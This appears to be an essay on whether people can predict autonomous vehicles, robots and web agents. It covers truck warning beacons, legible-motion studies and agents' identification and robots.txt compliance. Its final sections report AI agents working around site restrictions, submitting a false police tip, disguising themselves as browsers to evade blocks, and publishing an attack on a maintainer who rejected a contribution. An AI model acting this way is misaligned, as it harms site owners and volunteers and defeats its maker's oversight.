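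The point about bends seems the strongest, because a driver can put a triangle before the bend, while the beacon is fixed to the truck. On a straight road at night, the beacon may well be better because it is higher and brighter, the wind can't blow it over, and nobody has to walk along a dark hard shoulder to set it up.

The regulator approved the beacons from 7 October 2026, for five years. It concluded that they would be at least as safe as triangles, given the earlier studies, the test data and a set of conditions:

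- the beacons must flash amber forwards and backwards, meet a set brightness and have backup power;
- they must come on within five minutes of a stop and work alongside the hazard lights;
- the trucks may not carry passengers or hazardous materials;
- operators must report every year, and within five days of certain crashes.

Garner-Bunch (2026) reports in *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* that driverless-truck companies welcomed the decision. Any company with equivalent trucks can use the exemption if it notifies the regulator and meets the conditions, so different makers' trucks should give much the same warning. Tow trucks and road crews already use flashing amber lights, so the signal isn't wholly new to drivers. When machines can't follow a human convention, having all makers adopt the nearest one that people know looks like a good substitute. The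 regulator can drop the exemption when it expires, although Aurora expects its fleet could grow to thousands of trucks by then.

### Measuring surprise

Regulators could find out whether people can predict driverless cars by asking every maker to report how often its cars surprise others. The cars already carry sensors that face in all directions, so a maker could count how often the driver behind brakes hard, how often someone honks, and how often a pedestrian steps back onto the kerb. It should report these for each city, and before and after each major software update. Human-driven cars with the same sensors on the same streets would provide the comparison.

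Such a study would need far less driving than one based on crashes. Suppose the driver behind a human-driven car brakes hard once every 200 miles. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in that rate behind driverless cars, researchers would need roughly 330,000 miles with each kind of car, which is about 0.1% of the distance Waymo has already driven.

The counts would have to use common definitions, or a maker could improve its record by not counting gentle honks. They would also miss people who are surprised but don't react. Researchers could test for this by showing people short videos that stop just before a car acts and asking what the car will do next. If people guessed as well for driverless cars as for human drivers, and as well for one maker's cars as for another's, the case for new common signals would be much weaker. The videos should include cones, patrol cars and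 dead traffic lights, because results averaged over ordinary streets would hide the cases where people most need to guess right.

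## Can people read the intent of robots they have never met?

Every car has a front and a back, and nearly all have indicators in roughly the same places, but robots have much less in common. One may be an arm bolted to a bench, another a box on six wheels, a drone or a humanoid. Someone who has learned to read one robot may have learned little about the next. The cues most likely to carry over are those that don't depend on a robot's shape, such as its path, and those that people already use with each other, such as a turn of the head.

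### Predictable and legible motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) showed that predictability and legibility are different properties and can conflict. Motion is predictable if it matches what someone who knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. Roboticists had often assumed that predictable motion would also be legible.

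Suppose a robot arm is reaching for the right-hand cup of two, which stand 20 cm apart and 40 cm in front of its hand. A straight path is the most predictable, but at first it could lead to either cup. A path that swings out to the right soon rules out the left cup. This helps someone who has just walked in, but it looks odd to the colleague who asked for the right-hand cup.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, set out a model of how an observer guesses the goal. The observer assumes that the robot is efficient, meaning that it keeps some cost low, such as the length of its path. Once the hand has moved from its start *S* to a point *Q*, the probability of a goal *G* is:

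P(*G* | path so far) ∝ P(*G*) × exp(−*C* − *V*_G(*Q*)) / exp(−*V*_G(*S*))

- P(*G*) is how likely the observer thought the goal was beforehand;
- *C* is the cost of the path so far;
- *V*_G(*Q*) and *V*_G(*S*) are the lowest possible costs of reaching the goal from *Q* and from *S*;
- ∝ means that the results are then scaled so that they add up to 1.

A goal is therefore likely if the path so far is an efficient start toward it. In the example, both cups are equally far from the start, so *C* and *V*_G(*S*) cancel and only the remaining distances matter. Suppose the observer initially considers both cups equally likely and every 5 cm adds 1 to the cost. Halfway through the direct reach, the hand is 20.6 cm from the right cup and 25 cm from the left one. The difference in cost is 0.88, so the probability of the right cup is 1 / (1 + *e*^−0.88), or 71%.

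The table compares this with an exaggerated path, on which the hand is 8, 13 and 13 cm to the right of its starting line at the three later points.

| Progress | Probability of right cup, direct path | Probability of right cup, exaggerated path |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| One quarter | 58% | 73% |
| Halfway | 71% | 89% |
| Three quarters | 88% | 95% |

The legibility score is an average of the probability given to the true goal, *G*\*, in which early moments count most:

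legibility = ∫ P(*G*\* | path up to *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* ÷ ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

One choice for the weight is *f*(*t*) = *T* − *t*, where *T* is the duration of the movement. It falls steadily to zero at the end, when anyone can see which cup the hand has reached. Weighting the four rows of the table 4, 3, 2 and 1 gives the direct path a score of 0.60 and the exaggerated path 0.69. The model scores predictability as exp(−*C*). The exaggerated path is about 3 cm longer, so its predictability is 53% of the direct path's.

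Exaggeration doesn't always help. If the robot is reaching for the middle of three cups, a detour to either side suggests the wrong cup, so the direct path is the most legible.

### How much does legible motion help?

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person reaching for one of two objects. Some participants knew the goal and rated how well the movement matched the one they had imagined. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal.

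The direct path matched expectations better, by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. The exaggerated path led to earlier correct answers, with an average score of 6.75, compared with 5.73 for the direct path and 2.5 for random guessing. Both differences were statistically significant, but the choice of path explained only about 2% of the variation in people's responses.

HERB was an exception on predictability, since people expected the exaggerated path at least as much as the direct one. Five more people were asked how HERB would reach for the object, and each gave a different answer. One thought its large hand would knock over the other object if it went straight. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would push against the other object for support. A robot maker therefore can't assume that newcomers will expect the path its engineers find natural.

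A second study, with 297 usable responses, tested seven degrees of exaggeration using the dot. Legibility improved as exaggeration increased to a moderate level, then stopped improving. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of the movement. They were less confident when the path was the most exaggerated one than when it was the moderate one, and more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither object.

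In later experiments, people worked with robots. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) found that people collaborated more fluently with a robot that moved legibly than with one that moved predictably. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a person and a robot shared control of an arm. Legible motion showed people which goal the robot had inferred, so they could stop steering sooner. Their effort fell by 27%, but the task took 12% longer.

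Most early tests used two or three objects on an otherwise empty table. In *Through the Clutter*, Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024) asked 40 people to guess which of five or twenty objects a robot was reaching for. They compared an established method of planning legible motion, which keeps the hand high until it is above its target, with their own, which steers the hand around other objects. The two methods did about equally well with five objects, but the new one was clearly better with twenty. Good results with only a few objects are therefore weak evidence that people could read a robot's intent in a kitchen or on a busy pavement.

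### Which side will it pass on?

A pedestrian who meets a robot in a corridor needs to know which side it will pass on, but has little interest in its destination. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) tested this difference with 45 people in a corridor two metres wide. Each person walked from end to end placing stickers on boards, while a slim wheeled robot repeatedly came the other way.

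The robot moved in five different ways. For each, the table shows how competent people thought the robot was, and how long before their closest point the robot and the person were on course to pass comfortably, with at least 80 cm between their centres.

| What the robot's movement conveyed | Time before closest point | Competence (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| The side on which the two were already starting to pass | 1.63 s | 5.75 |
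| The side the person seemed less likely to take | 1.16 s | 5.66 |
| A side chosen at random | 1.22 s | 5.05 |
| Nothing in particular | 0.28 s | 5.05 |
| Its destination | 0.08 s | 4.62 |

This robot showed its destination by driving straight down the corridor, which was useless because the robot could only be going to the far end. Participants complained that it ignored where they were.

Showing a side early seems to have mattered more for coordination than following people's existing habits. People in the corridor had a convention, since 69% of all encounters ended with the two passing on the same side. That share was 81% when the robot showed only its destination and about half when it picked a side at random, yet with the random robot, the two sorted out their paths more than a second earlier. But people rated the random robot no more competent than one that signalled nothing, and they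 gave the best ratings to the two robots that adapted to the person. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that this experiment can't fully separate being clear from being considerate.

A further experiment repeated three of the conditions with 45 other people, who listened to a recording and answered questions on a phone as they walked. Their ratings no longer differed between the robots, but their paths still did. The first method in the table gave them 2.35 seconds before the closest point, compared with 0.81 seconds for the robot that conveyed nothing. Legible movement may therefore help people who are hardly aware of it.

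The participants in the first study were 22 years old on average, mostly fairly familiar with robotics, and met the same robot repeatedly. The robot moved at only a third of a metre per second. The study is therefore better evidence about how people coordinate with a slow robot they are getting used to than about first meetings.

### Turn signals, arrows and turning heads

*Unclogging Our Arteries* (Hart, Mirsky and colleagues, 2019) studied first meetings by having each participant walk down a corridor towards a wheeled robot just once. The robot always moved to its own left, into the path of anyone who kept right, as North Americans usually do. It signalled when the person was four metres away and turned at 2.75 metres, which left little time to react to the turn itself.

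When a strip of lights blinked on the side the robot was about to take, like a car's indicator, all 11 participants got in its way. When a face on a screen turned towards that side instead, 8 of 16 other participants stayed out of its way. With so few people, the true share who would do so after seeing the face could be anywhere from about 25% to 75%, but the face clearly worked better than the lights.

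The failure of the lights is surprising, because everyone in the corridor must have seen thousands of car indicators. One possible reason is that a light on one side of an oncoming robot could mean either "I am going this way" or "pass me here". A car's lane usually makes clear which is meant, but a corridor has no lanes.

People learned the signal quickly, however. *Interaction and Autonomy in RoboCup@Home and Building-Wide Intelligence* (2018) describes an earlier trial by the same team, in which participants could not understand the lights either. The researchers then had the robot make one turn with its indicator on, in view of the participant, before the two met in the corridor. Nobody explained the signal, but according to Hart and colleagues this was enough for people to understand it. On a pavement, a robot may not get to demonstrate its signal first. If all makers used the same signal,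 seeing one robot use it might be enough for people to understand it on any other.

People may understand a robot's turning head because they rely on the same cue from one another. Hart's team had two researchers walk towards people in a busy student building, sometimes looking away from the side they were about to take. The researcher and the other person collided, brushed past each other or had to dodge in 49% of encounters when the researcher looked the wrong way, and in 30% when the researcher looked the right way. However, the team also cites a virtual-reality study in which characters' eye contact with people crossing their path did not significantly help those people work out where the characters were going.

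Some artificial signals do better than the indicator. Hart and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Shrestha and others in which a robot projected an arrow onto the floor to show its path, and people passing it in a corridor understood. The arrow points to where the robot will go, so people have less to guess.

People need such signals even more from drones, which can set off in any direction and have no face. In *Communicating directionality in flying robots*, Szafir, Mutlu and Fong (2015) fitted drones with a ring of lights and tested four ways of showing where the drones would fly next. Three of the four helped people predict the direction faster and more accurately than they could from flight alone.

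Newcomers seem to understand signals that point at a place, such as an arrow or a turned head, more easily than a code such as a blinking strip. The evidence comes from small studies of different robots, mainly about direction, and nobody seems to have compared all these signals on one machine. Pointing can't convey messages such as "I have broken down" or "I am waiting for you", so people will probably have to learn what a light with one of those meanings stands for.

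### What people learn from watching one robot

People find a robot's movements harder to learn than its signals. *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa) tested how well people could predict the robot HERB's reaching movements before and after watching 13 examples. Each time, participants picked the movement they expected from three options, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

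When HERB moved in a fairly natural way, the accuracy of 25 people rose from 62% to 77%. The researchers then made HERB move its shoulder more and its wrist less, which is unlike the way people reach. With these movements, the accuracy of 24 other people rose from 34% to only 48%. When the natural movement was one of the options, more people still chose it than the one they had just watched. Accuracy did not improve further when people saw 21 or 29 examples instead of 13.

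Even with the natural movements, people got no better at predicting reaches to the edges of the table, which the examples had left out. What people learn about one robot may therefore not extend far to another maker's robot, and makers can't rely on the public getting used to a robot that moves strangely.

Familiarity can also make people less careful. Sixteen people stood as close to the robot HERB as they could without expecting its arm to hit them. After watching examples of its motion, they stood about seven inches (19 cm) closer on average, and half of them were too close to be safe. Someone used to one company's robots might stand just as close to another company's robot that has a longer arm.

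### Pavement robots and disabled pedestrians

The corridor problem also occurs with robots on public pavements. In the West Hollywood collision of 2025, the robot and Mark Chaney's mobility scooter may have kept choosing the same side, as two people do when each tries to step aside for the other. The corridor study suggests that a robot should pick a side early, signal its choice and adapt if the person is already heading there.

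People on scooters and in wheelchairs need this information sooner than people on foot, because they can't step sideways. Suppose a scooter travelling at 2 metres per second is heading towards a robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second in the opposite direction. If the robot signals at four metres, as in Hart's experiment, the rider has about 1.1 seconds before they meet. A rider who needs three seconds to notice, slow down and steer would need the signal from at least 10.5 metres away.

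Legible movement also doesn't help once the robot has stopped. The robot that halted in front of Girma's guide dog gave no sign of whether it was waiting, processing or broken. A stationary robot can only communicate through an explicit signal, and lights, arrows and turning heads are useless to someone who can't see them. People who know the language can understand a spoken phrase such as "waiting for you to pass" without any training. A tone can work across languages, but people have to learn what it means first.

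### Humanoids at work

Humanoids may not be the easiest robots to read, even though people have a lifetime's experience of human bodies. In the 2014 experiment, exaggerated movement helped viewers less when a person performed it than when the dot or HERB did. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that people have such firm expectations of human movement that even small departures from them reduce confidence. If people apply the same expectations to humanoids, makers will have less room to exaggerate the robots' movements.

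A human shape can also mislead people. A humanoid may have cameras in its chest or all round its head, so people can't tell what it sees from the way its face points. Workers know that a colleague may not notice someone stepping behind them, but they can't tell whether the same is true of the robot. Hart's robot turned its head only as a signal, and the movement didn't affect what it saw. If one maker's humanoids turn their heads before they walk and another's don't, workers who rely on the cue with the first will misjudge when the second is about to move.

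Companies have so far avoided much of this problem by keeping humanoid robots apart from people. Agility Robotics' Digit, for example, started work in a Georgia warehouse in 2024 in an area that people stayed out of. This separation protects workers well, but it provides no evidence about whether they can read the robot's intent.

### What safety standards require

Robot safety standards deal mainly with preventing injury and leave most outward signals to makers. Three are especially relevant:

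- **ISO 10218:2025** covers industrial robots and the workplaces that use them. It limits hazards through measures such as guards, safe speeds and limits on contact force. Its scope excludes service robots that the public can come near, and it assumes that employers can train their workers.
- **ISO 13482**, from 2014, covers personal care robots, and its revision extends to service robots more generally. The 2014 edition lists people's failure to notice a robot as a hazard, for instance because it moves quietly. A maker can deal with this by adding a sound or a light, but the standard sets no common meaning for either.
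- **ISO 25785-1**, which ISO has been drafting since 2025, is for industrial robots that must keep balancing to stay upright, including humanoids.

Humanoid robots have to balance, which complicates the emergency stop. On most machines, pressing the red button makes the moving parts safe, but a humanoid that loses power may fall on whoever pressed it. Makers will need a different safe state, such as crouching before the power cuts out, and bystanders will need to know which one to expect, so the emergency stop is a good candidate for a common rule.

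Other proposals would standardise how makers describe behaviour to each other. Nyman's *Behaviora* (September 2026) proposes giving each behaviour, such as reaching for an object, a permanent address that any robot or software agent could use. A separate profile would set the style, and a "compiler" would turn the behaviour and profile into commands for a particular body. Nyman demonstrated the idea on a simulated, pre-programmed arm that touched a ball in three styles: neutral, like a ballet dancer and like a small child. Nyman also mentions work on a draft ISO standard, 26264-1, for data about humanoids.

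Such a scheme could help makers share behaviours and investigators compare what two robots were doing. It would not by itself help bystanders, because two robots could use the same address for "reach" and move so differently that a person who had learned to read one would misread the other. To make robots easier to read, the shared description would have to include what people can see, such as how early a robot must show which side it will take.

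### Does learning one robot help with the next?

Common signals are based on the assumption that experience with one maker's robot helps people read another's, but researchers have hardly tested this. *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) looked at trust, which is related to but different from being able to tell what a robot will do. It found that people's trust in a robot at one task affects their trust in it at another, depending on how similar and how difficult the tasks are. It left open whether trust would also transfer to a new but similar robot.

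Experimenters often try to prevent this kind of transfer. Dragan and Srinivasa showed each participant only one of the dot, HERB or the person, because seeing one could change what people expected of another. That was sensible for their purpose, but it meant they could not measure the transfer, which is the effect that matters here.

A direct test would use robots of different shapes from at least two makers. Each participant would meet the same unfamiliar robot once, in a corridor like Hart's. Before that, one group would meet no robot, a second would meet another maker's robot that used the same signals, and a third would meet one that used different signals. Researchers would then count how many people in each group got in the unfamiliar robot's way.

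If half the people with no experience did so, as with the turning head, researchers would need roughly 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 30%. That is a modest number, although each person can be tested only once, at their first meeting with the robot.

If only the second group did better than the first, the case for common signals would be strong. If the second and third both did better by about the same amount, general experience of robots would explain the improvement, and makers could keep their own signals. The third group might also do worse than people with no experience, because they had learned a meaning that no longer applied. Makers would then have a reason to agree even on signals that people learn easily.

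The same test should include a robot that uses no lights or sounds and shows which side it will pass on by moving that way early. If newcomers read that robot as well as the second group read theirs, makers could leave out signals for passing and keep them for things movement can't express. The test should also include enough blind people and wheelchair users to give separate results for each.

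## Will web agents identify themselves and respect site rules when it costs them?

In an invented example, a maker's web agent names itself in every request, and so many sites block it that it completes only 60% of its tasks. It would complete 85% if it disguised itself as an ordinary browser, but each time a site caught it, the maker would lose the value of two tasks, say through a refund and a closed account. If sites catch it on 5% of tasks, the disguise is worth 0.85 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.75 of a task on average, compared with 0.60 without it. The maker does better with an honest agent only if sites would catch a disguised one on more than 12.5% of tasks.

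Sites can raise that catch rate, or they can let declared agents do more:

| Tasks a declared agent completes | Catch rate above which honesty pays |
|---|---|
| 60% | 12.5% |
| 70% | 7.5% |
| 75% | 5% |
| 80% | 2.5% |

If sites catch 5% of hidden agents, letting declared agents complete just over 75% of their tasks works as well as raising the catch rate to just over 12.5%. The first approach may be easier, because sites already know which agents are declared, whereas makers can respond to better detection with better disguises.

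The size of the penalty matters too. If a maker that gets caught loses only the current task, it gains from hiding as long as sites catch fewer than about 29% of attempts.

A site saves money immediately by blocking the agents that are easiest to recognise, which are the honest ones. It has little reason to consider how this affects makers, because one site's decision barely changes what they do. But if most sites block honest agents, makers learn to disguise theirs. Honest identification is therefore closer to a social norm than to a convention in Lewis's sense, since a maker can gain by being the only one to break it.

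### What declaring costs today

The best measurement of how much access agents lose by identifying themselves comes from *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work for Evolutionairy AI, which has an interest in agents' access to shops and a commercial partner that runs a shopping agent. In September they visited the home pages of 555 merchants' sites with two programs that named themselves and their operator. At 105 sites (18.9%), neither program could read the page. The share was 8% for sports and venue sites, 29% for retailers and 43% for travel sites, though the sample included only 35 travel sites.

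They also examined four large merchants in depth. Three refused the declared programs access to their offer pages, but all three sites opened when an AI assistant used an ordinary browser with a person present. That looks much like the gap in the invented example. However, de Valois-Franklin and colleagues never sent the same programs without their names, so they can't show that the names caused the refusals. The sites may have blocked any automated visitor they didn't recognise.

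*Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) suggests that sites often fail to stop agents. In the study, eight automated browsers, some run by AI agents, visited 1,902 sites. On the first page, sites blocked agents and ordinary crawlers at similar rates, 5.3% to 8.1% of the time for the agents and 6.0% to 8.1% for the crawlers. But on inner pages served by Cloudflare, sites blocked a standard automated browser on 21.6% of pages and the agents on at most 1%.

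Sites may have detected more agents than they refused, since signs of a security check appeared on 17% to 24% of the agents' pages. But if catch rates for hidden agents are close to those denial rates, they are well below the 12.5% in the example. Part of the difficulty in detecting agents, according to *FP-Agent* (2026), is that the language model behind an agent can solve the puzzles that sites use to tell people from software.

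### Blocking, charging and admitting

Many sites now routinely block AI visitors. According to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025. Over the next six months, nearly seven times as many sites blocked AI crawlers as blocked search engines' crawlers. Sites block AI crawlers because they send few visitors in return for the pages they fetch. By Cloudflare's figures from mid-2025, Google's crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor it sent to a site, OpenAI's about 1,700 and Anthropic's about 73,000. Cloudflare benefits when such numbers alarm site owners, but that interest alone can't explain such large differences.

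Those ratios describe crawlers, but agents that act for a person raise a related problem because they don't look at advertisements. Rijo reports that in November 2026 Cloudflare's customers became able to block some agents only on pages that carry ads. A newspaper could use this option to keep agents out of its articles but let them renew a subscription.

Sites can also charge agents for access. In August 2026 Cloudflare announced wallets for AI agents, with identification optional (Manic, 2026, *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*). Agents have less reason to hide if they pay, and site owners who object only to the cost of serving agents have less reason to ask who sent them. But payment per page doesn't cover reuse. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI keep copies of the pages they fetch and use them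 to answer other customers' questions. The site is paid once, and its owner can't tell how many people read the result.

Sites that want to admit agents sometimes block them. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues found 12 sites that published llms.txt, a file meant to help AI systems read a site, although neither declared program could open the home page. They also found 63 sites that refused even requests for robots.txt. Under the standard, a crawler that is refused this file may carry on as if the site had no rules.

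### Do bots obey robots.txt?

In early 2025, Kim, Bock and colleagues at Duke University ran the largest controlled test, reported in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025). Every two weeks, they made the rules in one busy university site's robots.txt file stricter. They then counted how many of each bot's requests followed the rules.

| Rule for most bots | All bots | AI search crawlers | Browsers run by scripts |
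|---|---|---|---|
| Wait 30 seconds between pages | 62% | 90% | 4% |
| Visit only one part of the site | 31% | 67% | 28% |
| Stay out entirely | 26% | 35% | 1% |

Bots were least likely to follow the rules that restricted them most. But the averages count requests, so a bot that ignores robots.txt and fetches thousands of pages affects them far more than one that reads the file and leaves. Some of the compliance was also accidental, because many bots already waited more than 30 seconds between pages before any rule required it.

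Compliance varied widely between bots. Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Amazon's Amazonbot followed both access rules completely. Apple promised that its crawler would respect robots.txt, but only 4% of the crawler's requests complied with the total ban. PerplexityBot, whose maker made no such promise, kept to the permitted part of the site in 90% of its requests but complied with the total ban in only 20%. Kim and colleagues caution that impostors may have used some of these names. Their results also cover only bots that give a recognisable name, which probably makes bots in general look better behaved than they are.

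Chen and colleagues tested software that fetches a web page when a person asks a question. Between September and November 2026, they put a different code on each test page so they could match an answer to the request that produced it, even if the request used a false name.

| Company | Name the software sends | Did it request robots.txt? | Typical requests per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude-User | Yes, almost always | 1 |
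| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | No | 1 |
| xAI | An ordinary Mac browser | None traceable to it | 6 |

xAI's requests came from more than a thousand networks. In a sample of 100, only 38 came from hosting companies, so a site that blocked data centres would have missed most of them. The test sites allowed every visitor, which means that nobody in this experiment disobeyed a ban. Still, software that never reads the file can't follow it.

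Together, the two studies show OpenAI moving away from a convention. Kim and colleagues recorded OpenAI's promise that ChatGPT-User would respect robots.txt. ChatGPT-User had mostly ignored the milder rule about which part of the site to visit, but under the total ban of 2025 it requested only the robots.txt file. OpenAI now states that, because people trigger these fetches, "robots.txt rules may not apply". It could make that change without anyone's agreement, and a site owner who relied on the promise would have had to reread the documentation to find out.

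### How many agents say what they are?

The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey by researchers at Cambridge, MIT and other institutions, covers 30 widely used agents. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2025 and found that:

- 21 agents had no documented practice of disclosing by default, to users or anyone else, that they were AI;
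- seven had published stable names and address ranges that a site could check;
- six explicitly used browser-like names and home or local addresses, which makes them resemble human visitors;
- one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests;
- 16 had no clear statement about robots.txt, the puzzles that screen out bots, or how they access sites.

Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, so an agent without documentation may still identify itself. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four of the 30. One maker, Browser Use, advertised that its agent could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

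An agent can also look like a person without anyone intending to disguise it. Many agents run inside a version of Chromium, the software behind Google's Chrome, and send whatever name that browser sends. Their makers would have to take an extra step to identify them as agents. Failing to do so is less serious than forging an identity, but the site owner is just as unable to tell that the visitor is an agent.

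Chatbots that only read pages seem more likely to identify themselves. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) traced marked text from test websites into chatbots' answers. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini got the text through bots with publicly known names. ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, got it through both a named bot and what appeared to be a Chrome browser, while the chatbot Solar got it only through visitors with browser names.

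Signing has spread since the Index closed. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, reports that Amazon's hosted agent browser now signs its traffic and that Google signs some of its agent's requests. Google calls its version experimental and advises sites to keep checking addresses first. Rijo attributes 57.4% of web requests to machines, but a list of companies that sign is little help in estimating what share of those requests is signed. Cloudflare checks signatures across its network, so it is well placed to publish that share, but it has a commercial interest in signing, and somebody else should check the figure.

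Even when an agent gives an honest name, a site owner may not be able to find out who runs it. *A Scanner Named ARWP* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes 56 requests that a blogger found in August 2026 from an unfamiliar visitor called "arwp-scanner/0.1", which had read robots.txt before anything else. The first automated guess, that it was probing WordPress sites, was wrong. The name eventually led to an open-source project and the addresses to computers that GitHub rents out, but neither revealed who had run the scan.

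### Is an agent that acts for a person a crawler?

OpenAI and Perplexity, an AI search company, rely on a distinction between crawlers, which collect pages in bulk for their owners' purposes, and agents, which open a page for someone who wants something from it and could have opened it themselves. According to Staufer and colleagues, Perplexity argues that its assistants "work just like a human assistant" and so need not follow robots.txt. The robots.txt standard gives this view some support because it was written for crawlers.

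Site owners can answer that the page still goes to software, which may fetch far more than a person would. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which one question led to between 10 and 40 fetches. Their own finding about stored copies weakens the comparison with a human assistant more, because an assistant who reads a page for one client does not normally keep it and use it to answer thousands of others. A service that does this fetches the page for one person but then reuses it for its own purposes.

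The distinction seems sound for an agent that books one room or checks one price, but it only supports allowing such an agent onto a site. It doesn't justify disguising the agent, since a human assistant who phones a hotel for somebody else can say so.

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of switching to undeclared crawlers when sites blocked its named ones. Cloudflare had set up new websites that barred crawlers, asked Perplexity about them, and received answers describing their contents. *Whose Agent Are You* (2026) describes the alleged method as impersonating legitimate users by sending a false browser name. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's, and that fetching a page for a user is not crawling.

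The second reply addresses why somebody fetched the pages, but not whether they hid their identity while doing so. Cloudflare sells protection against the behaviour it reported. No independent measurement seems to have established who sent the traffic.

### Amazon against Perplexity

Amazon and Perplexity went to court over Comet, Perplexity's browser, which includes an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its store. Perplexity then declined to send a name that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Perplexity faced the choice in the invented example, except that Amazon had made clear it would not let a declared agent complete any tasks.

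Amazon sued Perplexity for computer fraud in November 2025, alleging that it failed to disclose when Comet was shopping and refused to stop, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026). Amazon also complained of privacy risks, a worse shopping experience and the work of filtering out AI traffic before it could charge advertisers. On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop for the time being. The court reasoned that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even if Amazon's customers had given theirs, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

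The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned that order on 4 August. It was the first appeals court to consider how the federal anti-hacking law applies to AI agents (Wilson Sonsini, *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision*, 2026). According to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*, the court held that the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. The judges added that a ban "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

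Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The lawsuit continues in the lower court.

Retail Insight Network reports that the judges confined the decision to the facts before them and set no general rule about agents. They considered whether Perplexity had probably broken anti-hacking laws, not whether a shop must serve an agent it detects. For now, though, the ruling makes it less risky for agents to hide their identity in the western United States, because it weakens one of the heaviest penalties a site could threaten. Sites that want agents to identify themselves will have to rely more on detection, contracts or offers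 of better access.

### Request rates, forms and code contributions

An agent can identify itself and still behave badly towards a site. An overloaded server can send a message called Retry-After, which tells visitors how long to wait. When Chen and colleagues asked for a ten-second wait, none of the three companies' software waited and then tried again. Anthropic's gave up after one attempt, OpenAI's sometimes retried too early, and xAI's sent its usual burst of overlapping requests. When a test page redirected visitors in an endless loop, OpenAI's software followed one redirect, Anthropic's nine and xAI's between 57 and 77.

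If people ask 1,000 questions a day that lead to the same small site, software that sends six requests per question instead of one raises the site's daily visits from 1,000 to 6,000. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, estimates that AI bots account for about 35% of page views but over 65% of its most expensive requests, because they disproportionately request rarely read pages that it has to fetch from its main data centres.

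There is much less evidence about what agents do with forms, partly because careful researchers don't submit them. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues stopped before any shopping cart or booking step, since a seemingly harmless click can reserve scarce stock or send somebody a message. Forms also matter more than page views for this reason, because a needless enquiry can take up a hotel owner's evening, while a needless page view costs only a fraction of a penny.

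Makers differ in how much they leave to the agent. ChatGPT Agent asks its user to approve sensitive steps such as checkout. Staufer and colleagues found that Comet worked on its own once a user had set it a task. Approval protects the user's money, but it doesn't protect an owner from receiving forty enquiries from people comparing prices.

The same problem is more severe for open-source software projects, where anyone can propose changes to the code. An agent can write a proposal in minutes, but a volunteer must then read it. Suppose a project receives 20 such proposals a week and each takes half an hour to check. If two are useful, volunteers have spent ten hours to get them.

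In February 2026 an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because the project wanted a human who understood each contribution. The agent then published a blog post attacking him. It had not hidden that it was an AI, so a disclosure rule would not have helped. Shambaugh needed the agent to accept his refusal, and he needed someone to complain to when it didn't.

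### When the maker's policy is not enough

Anthropic does well on most of these measures, since its software names itself and reads robots.txt. But in October 2026 the company reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

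Fortune reported that in July a Claude model submitted a false tip through a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

These incidents happened during tests and internal use, so they don't show how often customers' agents do such things. Anthropic also deserves some credit for publishing them, and companies that have published nothing may not have looked as hard. Still, the incidents cast doubt on the invented example's assumption that the maker decides whether its agent will be honest. A crawler follows rules that an engineer wrote, but an agent built on a language model chooses many of its own steps. If its training rewards finishing tasks, it may learn to get round a block that its maker has promised to respect. A written policy is therefore evidence of what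 a company intends, but testing is needed to find out whether its agents follow it.

### What an audit would have to compare

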